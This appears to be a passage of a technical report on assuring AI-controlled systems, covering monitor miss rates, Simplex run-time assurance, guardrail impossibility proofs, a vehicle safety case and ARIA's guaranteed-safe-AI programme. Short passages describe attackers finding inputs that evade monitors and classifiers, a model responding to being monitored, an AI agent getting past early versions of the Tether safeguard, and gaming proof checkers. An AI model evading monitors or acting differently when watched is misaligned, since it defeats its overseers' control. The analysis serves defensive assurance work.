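An operator can start with limited exposure and extend it as failure-free operation accumulates. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues on this approach, called *confidence bootstrapping*. If the assessor was 90% confident at the start that the system is perfect, the earlier bound gives at least a 97.4% chance of completing each new stage without failure, provided the stage is no longer than all the earlier ones together. A retrained controller is a new system, so the operator has to start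 again with a new prior.

A single running total can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate Bayesian estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. Each success or failure updates the estimate for the conditions in which it occurred. If the conditions are uncertain, the method divides the update among the possible conditions, so with an 80% chance that it was raining, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

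A network that detects objects in driving images found 65.3% of 24,650 people overall, and about the same share on clear days. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22, and the CUBICS estimate of the detection rate in those conditions is 25%. An exact 95% confidence interval for 5 of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, so the network is probably worse at detecting people in such fog, unless most of the 22 come from a few bad images.

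For a monitor, the separate estimates have to be weighted by the share of hazards that occur in each condition. Suppose the vehicle's monitor misses 1 hazard in 2,000 in dry weather and 1 in 100 in spray, and 1% of driving is in spray. Weighting by driving time gives a miss rate of about 0.6 in 1,000, which is within the limit. But if the controller creates hazards eleven times as often in spray, spray accounts for 10% of hazards, and the true miss rate is 1.45 in 1,000. Popov and Strigini warn against weighting by driving time in this way, and note that it can make the estimate too high or too low.

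The same calculation can be used for a change in the weather, which is a form of *distribution shift*. In a month with twice as much spray, the miss rate rises to about 2.2 in 1,000, even though the monitor and the controller haven't changed. An operator who has kept separate estimates can predict this rise from a weather forecast.

CUBICS may have too little data for each combination of conditions. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 combinations, so the fleet's original 3,000 hazards a year would average about three per combination. The estimate also leaves out conditions that nobody listed.

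A running total also gives old evidence as much weight as new, so it can be slow to show that a monitor has got worse. Suppose a monitor is allowed to miss 1 in 1,000 hazards and has missed 5 of 10,000 when its lidar deteriorates and the miss rate jumps to 1 in 100. After 500 more hazards and five more misses, the running total is 10 in 10,500, still just under the limit. An operator who looked only at the last 500 hazards would see a rate ten times the limit.

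### When somebody chooses the inputs

If *Q*(*x*) is the probability of demand *x* in the operational profile, and *m*(*x*) is 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if not, then

miss rate = sum of *Q*(*x*) × *m*(*x*) over all demands.

Weather and traffic determine *Q* independently of *m*, but an attacker picks *Q* and looks for demands where *m* is 1. Suppose one kind of black coat reflects too little laser light for the lidar to detect, and 1 pedestrian in 100,000 wears it. The coat hardly affects the miss rate in ordinary traffic, but somebody who wants to stage a collision can wear it every time. The miss rate against an attacker may be close to zero until the attacker learns of such a weakness, after which it is 100%.

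Testers can still measure how much work it takes to find a weakness. OpenAI reported a 6.5% miss rate for a classifier on its red-teamers' prompts. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about ten attempts, and could then reuse or share whatever worked. The effort needed for a first success is therefore a better measure of security than the average miss rate, and it changes whenever attackers learn something or the developer updates the classifier. A capable model may also respond to being monitored, which would affect the cases the monitor receives.

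A proof that covers every input does not depend on *Q*, so it holds whatever the attacker sends. An attacker has to look for a false assumption in the proof, as the AI agent did when it got past early versions of Tether. In the vehicle's formula, *P* keeps its meaning under attack because the bound already assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every hazard, but *F* and *u* lose theirs because the attacker can influence the number and kind of hazards.

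### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

On 9 June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, by NIST's Apostol Vassilev, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If it holds, no developer could ever claim a miss rate of zero for a classifier like Anthropic's.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. A *checker* accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. The argument then runs as follows:

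1. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many shorter programs, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker can confirm the statement for at least one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a confirmed case, and output that prompt.
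3. This search program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits.
4. It has therefore output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction. The checker cannot confirm any of these true statements.

The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or a guardrail would block it. It therefore does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. For example, the theorem applies to a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", because there are infinitely many such prompts, yet a simple text search catches them all. A guardrail that blocks every prompt would also let nothing harmful through, though it would be useless.

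A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of forbidden ones could exist in principle. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to test them all, but that limit is practical, not logical. The proof also has a gap, because in one of its two cases the statement about program length is false, and the proof counts it as a success when the checker does not confirm that statement.

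The practical conclusion is better supported by other evidence than by the proof. Vassilev notes that a request to show how people break the encryption used by banks could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. NIST advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, with the aim of making attacks require more resources than attackers have. An assessor can accept this evidence and advice, but cannot cite the theorem as proof that a particular monitor will fail or derive a failure rate from it.

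*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a limit on judging a program's behaviour before it runs. Suppose a gatekeeper reads each program and must decide whether it will ever perform a forbidden action. No set of rules with checkable evidence can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one, because such rules could be used to solve the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. That program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify it.

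This theorem assumes that programs may run indefinitely. If only the first *T* steps matter, a gatekeeper can settle every case, but for some programs this takes about as long as running them for all *T* steps. Pérez-Acle does not derive a probability of harm either. In simulations of 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle finds that the difficult cases come from adversaries and are not typical.

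A runtime monitor avoids this problem if it can check each action before allowing it, because it does not need to predict what the program will do later. A gatekeeper can also admit only programs that come with a proof of safety. It will raise false alarms by rejecting some safe programs, but an attacker can get an unsafe one past it only by finding a fault in the proof checker or in its assumptions.

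## Judging the safety case for a learning-enabled system

The safety case for the example vehicle must combine the proof, the tests, the field data and the assessor's judgments into one argument that a reviewer can challenge. This is easiest if the designers structured the vehicle so that the argument depends as little as possible on understanding the learned controller.

### Simplex and the moment to switch

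The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor hands control from a complex controller to a simple *fallback* controller. Engineers call the general approach *run-time assurance*.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the system's state is still *recoverable*, meaning that the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. At each check, the monitor may leave the controller in charge only if every state the system could reach before the next check is recoverable. At 10 metres per second, the example vehicle needs 12 metres to stop. If its monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another metre before the next check, so the monitor has to brake at 13 metres, unless the 12 metres already include that metre.

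Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove a guarantee for a version in which the controller gets a second chance:

1. The controller proposes an action, and the monitor checks it against the safety constraints.
2. If the action fails the check, the monitor sends the constraints to the controller, which proposes another.
3. If that also fails, the fallback takes over.

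Every action the vehicle takes has therefore either passed the check or come from the fallback. The proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action, and that from any recoverable state the fallback has a safe action leading to another recoverable state. It also assumes that the vehicle stays within the conditions where both of these hold.

Nothing in the proof depends on how the controller works, so for the hazards that the constraints describe, the guarantee survives retraining.

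### Evidence for the fallback

The theorem assumes a safe fallback, so the developers have to show separately that they have one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues that no response is safe in every situation. Even stopping, the obvious choice for a vehicle, can be dangerous. A robot that stops while balancing may fall, and one that stops while carrying a load may drop it. A car that stops to avoid one hazard may be hit by a train if it stops on a level crossing.

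Handing control to a person is often no better. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) notes that traditional safety engineering relied on a responsible human operator, and that emergency braking has to act faster than any human can. In the 1.5 seconds a driver might need to take over, the example vehicle travels 15 metres, more than its whole stopping distance.

The fallback also takes over in bad conditions, because the monitor triggers it only after the controller has gone wrong. The vehicle may be halfway through a turn on a wet road. Three thousand successful stops from a straight line on dry tarmac are weak evidence that the fallback would work there, so testers should start it from the states in which the monitor would hand over, including those at the edge of the recoverable set.

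### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Monitors of this kind tend to be overcautious. Bansal and colleagues start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose monitor detects obstacles in lidar data by geometry alone. It is certain to detect an obstacle *x* metres away if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This limits the vehicle's safe speed, because it must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. With invented values of 0.02 for *k* and 0.1 metres for *b*, the monitor is certain to detect a half-metre obstacle up to 20 metres away, and the example vehicle can stop within that distance from about 13 metres per second. The monitor has no lane information, so it may also brake for an object in the next lane.

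Synergistic Simplex gives the monitor the lane boundaries that the learned system has found. The monitor then brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable outputs like these. They argue that it is acceptable under a condition on how information flows between components:

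- The monitor may use a learned output if neither it nor the learned obstacle detector depends on the other. They put lane detection in this group.
- It may not use an output that feeds into the obstacle detector, because one fault could then defeat both the detector and its monitor.
- They leave outputs that depend on the obstacle detector to future work.

The resulting guarantee is that if obstacle detection fails and lane detection is right, the vehicle will not hit the obstacle. If both fail, the guarantee lapses. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error causes an accident by itself, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so when no monitor steps in, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. With invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of an accident when both have failed is:

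| Design | Formula | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | *f*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₁) | 55% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) | 28% |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 10% |

Under Bansal and colleagues' own formulas, faulty lane detection can introduce a new failure mode, because the older monitor would have stopped for an obstacle that the new one wrongly places in the next lane. They say it introduces none, since a car that misjudges its lane is unsafe anyway. Their condition on information flow doesn't make it rare for lane and obstacle detection to fail together, either. Both use the same sensor data, so glare could defeat them at once, just as spray defeated the controller and monitor in the earlier example. An assessor would have to measure how often this happens.

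The guarantee also assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles either stand still or move away. It therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks into the road.

In simulation, Bansal and colleagues made the learned system drive as if an obstacle were not there, with ten runs for each design. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the unmonitored system hit it every time and the two monitored ones never did. When it was beside the lane, there were no crashes, but the vehicle finished its route in only one run out of ten with the older monitor and in seven with the new one. In a separate simulator whose planner could accept the monitor's constraints and try again, the vehicle got past an obstacle in its own lane and finished in 29 of 39 runs. Ten runs without a collision support only an upper bound of about 26% on the collision rate at 95% confidence, so the case for safety rests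 on the proof. The experiments show how much less the new monitor interferes with driving.

A learned output poses less risk if it can add braking but not cancel it. The camera network that looks for children about to run could work this way alongside the lidar monitor. Its mistakes would cause needless stops, but they could not prevent the lidar monitor from braking.

### What current guidance requires

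The most direct guidance on run-time assurance is ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which is written mainly for drones. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to the usual practice of assuring a complex function during its design. The architecture surrounds that function with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a fallback called the recovery function. These parts must meet the assurance level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, and the developer must determine the safe boundaries and how much the system covers. A person may act as the recovery function. The 2021 edition was still current in mid-2026, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

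One advertised benefit of F3269 is that developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. That is reasonable if the monitor's constraints capture every relevant hazard. If they don't, the retraining results of Terrosi and colleagues are a reason to measure the hazards it misses again after an upgrade.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, also wants evidence about the learned component itself. In a September 2026 paper for other regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions about how developers chose and labelled their data, how the model handles unfamiliar conditions, and how the operator will detect falling performance, drifting data and misuse. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough alone. For AI tools used by aviation organisations, EASA applies a principle close to that of Simplex, under which a tool may need no qualification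 of its own if something independent fully verifies its output.

Much of this guidance was still in draft in late 2026:

- NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would write them into the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the regulator as still moving towards such requirements.
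- Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI concept paper came out in June 2026 for a ten-week consultation. EASA has extended it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may act with little or no human intervention.

Several documents apply to road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a fault in the monitor's code. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as a braking rule that ignores a child on the pavement. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. For functional safety in general, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, gives information but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI used inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that protects against an AI controller. The camera network is an example of the first, and the lidar monitor is an example of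 the second.

### The vehicle's safety case

The top claim for the example vehicle is that the controller's failures to brake cause at most one collision per million hours in the stated driving conditions. Seven sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The controller creates at most one hazard per 1,000 hours | Hazards counted in ordinary driving with the current controller | About ten hazards give only a rough rate, and reviewers may overlook some |
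| The braking rule flags all but 5 in 10,000 of them | Hazards that people identified without using the rule | Real hazards are too rare to collect, and simulated ones may differ from them |
| The chance of a design fault that causes misses is at most 2 in 10,000 | Proof of the code, checks on the specification, tests on the real hardware | No track record of similar monitors supports the number |
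| Lidar and brake failures cause at most one collision per 10 million hours | Component records, tests in dirt and spray, analysis of shared parts | Spray may confuse the controller and blind the lidar together |
| Braking leads to a safe state wherever the monitor calls for it | Track tests from the worst handover states, with a full load and worn tyres | In some places, stopping is itself dangerous |
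| Needless stops stay within their separate allowance | False alarms and their consequences in ordinary driving | The share of needless stops that cause a collision is a guess |
| The other six claims remain true in use | Version records, inspections, field data, limits that trigger a new assessment | Retraining changes which hazards the controller creates |

The second and third sub-claims are the hardest to support, because the second needs thousands of hazards from this controller and the third depends mostly on judgment.

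The accident formula has no term for the fifth sub-claim, since it treats a hazard as dealt with once the vehicle has braked. If stopping sometimes causes a different accident, the developers have to add that risk to the formula or restrict where the vehicle may drive.

A reviewer should also challenge how the sub-claims fit together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes systems that fail even though each part has been verified, because the parts rely on incompatible assumptions. In the vehicle, the proof might assume braking at 5 metres per second squared, while the maintenance manual accepts tyres that allow only 4 on a wet road. The calculation also assumed that the assessor's doubts about the controller and the monitor are independent, but a misunderstanding of city traffic would affect both.

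### Questions for a reviewer

| Question | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|
| Who decided which test situations were hazards, and how? | The list comes from the monitor's own alarms |
| Which version of the monitored system created them? | The tests predate the latest retraining |
| How many independent demands did the monitor face? | The developer gives hours of operation or camera frames instead |
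| Is the failure rate per demand or per hour, and is it a mean or an upper bound? | The developer quotes a SIL without a demand rate |
| What does the proof assume, and who checks each assumption on the real system? | "Formally verified" appears without a list of assumptions |
| Where does the probability of a design fault come from? | It is exactly the number needed to meet the target |
| In which states did testers start the fallback? | All tests began in easy conditions, or the fallback is a person whose reaction time nobody measured |
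| What do the monitor and the monitored system share? | Separate suppliers or separate teams are the only evidence of independence |
| What happens after a false alarm? | The report gives only a detection rate |
| Could somebody choose the inputs on purpose? | An average miss rate stands in for the effort an attacker needs |
| What would make the developer withdraw the claim? | The case has a review date but no trigger |

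If an answer is weak, the reviewer should treat the sub-claim as unsupported and check whether the top claim holds without it. A weak answer doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. For the vehicle, the reviewer can usually do this check by replacing the doubtful number with a pessimistic one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The braking monitor has a short rule and a simple model of how vehicles stop. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending the same approach to much more capable AI, under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. In their framework, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification within the model.

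The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, first led by Dalrymple, around this idea. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says the original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". The thesis's design for physical systems is the Simplex architecture with a more ambitious model. It has a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a proof about all three together.

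The proponents' best argument is that a proof covers every situation in the model, including those no tester thought of, and that nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. The model doesn't have to describe the whole world if the AI works on a bounded task, such as balancing an electricity grid. As evidence that proofs work in practice, Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attempts to break them on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

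Sceptics doubt that anyone can write an adequate model and specification for less bounded tasks. Rueß and Burton were writing about systems such as self-driving cars, before the 2024 proposal, but their argument also applies to that proposal. They describe *open* environments, in which nobody can define the right behaviour for every set of conditions, and *semantic gaps* between what people intend and what they specify. These gaps widen when a system takes over decisions that people used to make by intuition or ethical judgment. The effect of a general-purpose assistant's answer depends on who reads it and what they do next, so a world model would have to predict how people behave. Even Tether, whose policy covers only an agent's use of files and networks, leaves out attacks that require a judgment about content.

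Both sides can accept the following bound:

probability of harm ≤ proved bound + probability that the model or specification is wrong in a way that matters.

The second term can be small for a file format or a network protocol, because people wrote the rules that define correct behaviour. For a vehicle, it includes the property gap, which assessors can try to measure. Nobody has a credible way to estimate it for an assistant that answers any question, so proving a smaller bound does not help there. The sceptics therefore have the better argument about unrestricted general-purpose AI, while the proponents have the better one about AI whose outputs pass through a narrow, well-defined channel.

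AI-written proofs, which take less human work, have strengthened the proponents' position on those narrow channels. The work needed for a proof used to grow too quickly with the size of the system, and Ammann expects AI to change this. But she also says that as proofs scale up, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. For the vehicle, easier proofs reduce the chance of a design fault but do not narrow the property gap. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argued that proof checkers are much harder for an AI to game than tests. That is still plausible, but the Lean kernel bugs of July 2026 show that gaming a proof checker is not impossible.

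The programme has moved towards software. In April 2025 it had nine teams working on quantitative safety guarantees for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Later that year, Dalrymple stopped the selection of a team to develop specialised AI because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications but let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that high-risk models had become openly available, which the original plan had assumed might not happen. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

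ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware. In its public account of earlier physical applications, ARIA highlights a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains, which has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes, and begun developing tools with industrial partners. The account includes no deployed physical system with a proved limit on its failure rate. ARIA gives timing and priorities as its reasons for the change of focus, so the change is not evidence that such guarantees are impossible. They remain largely untested, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.
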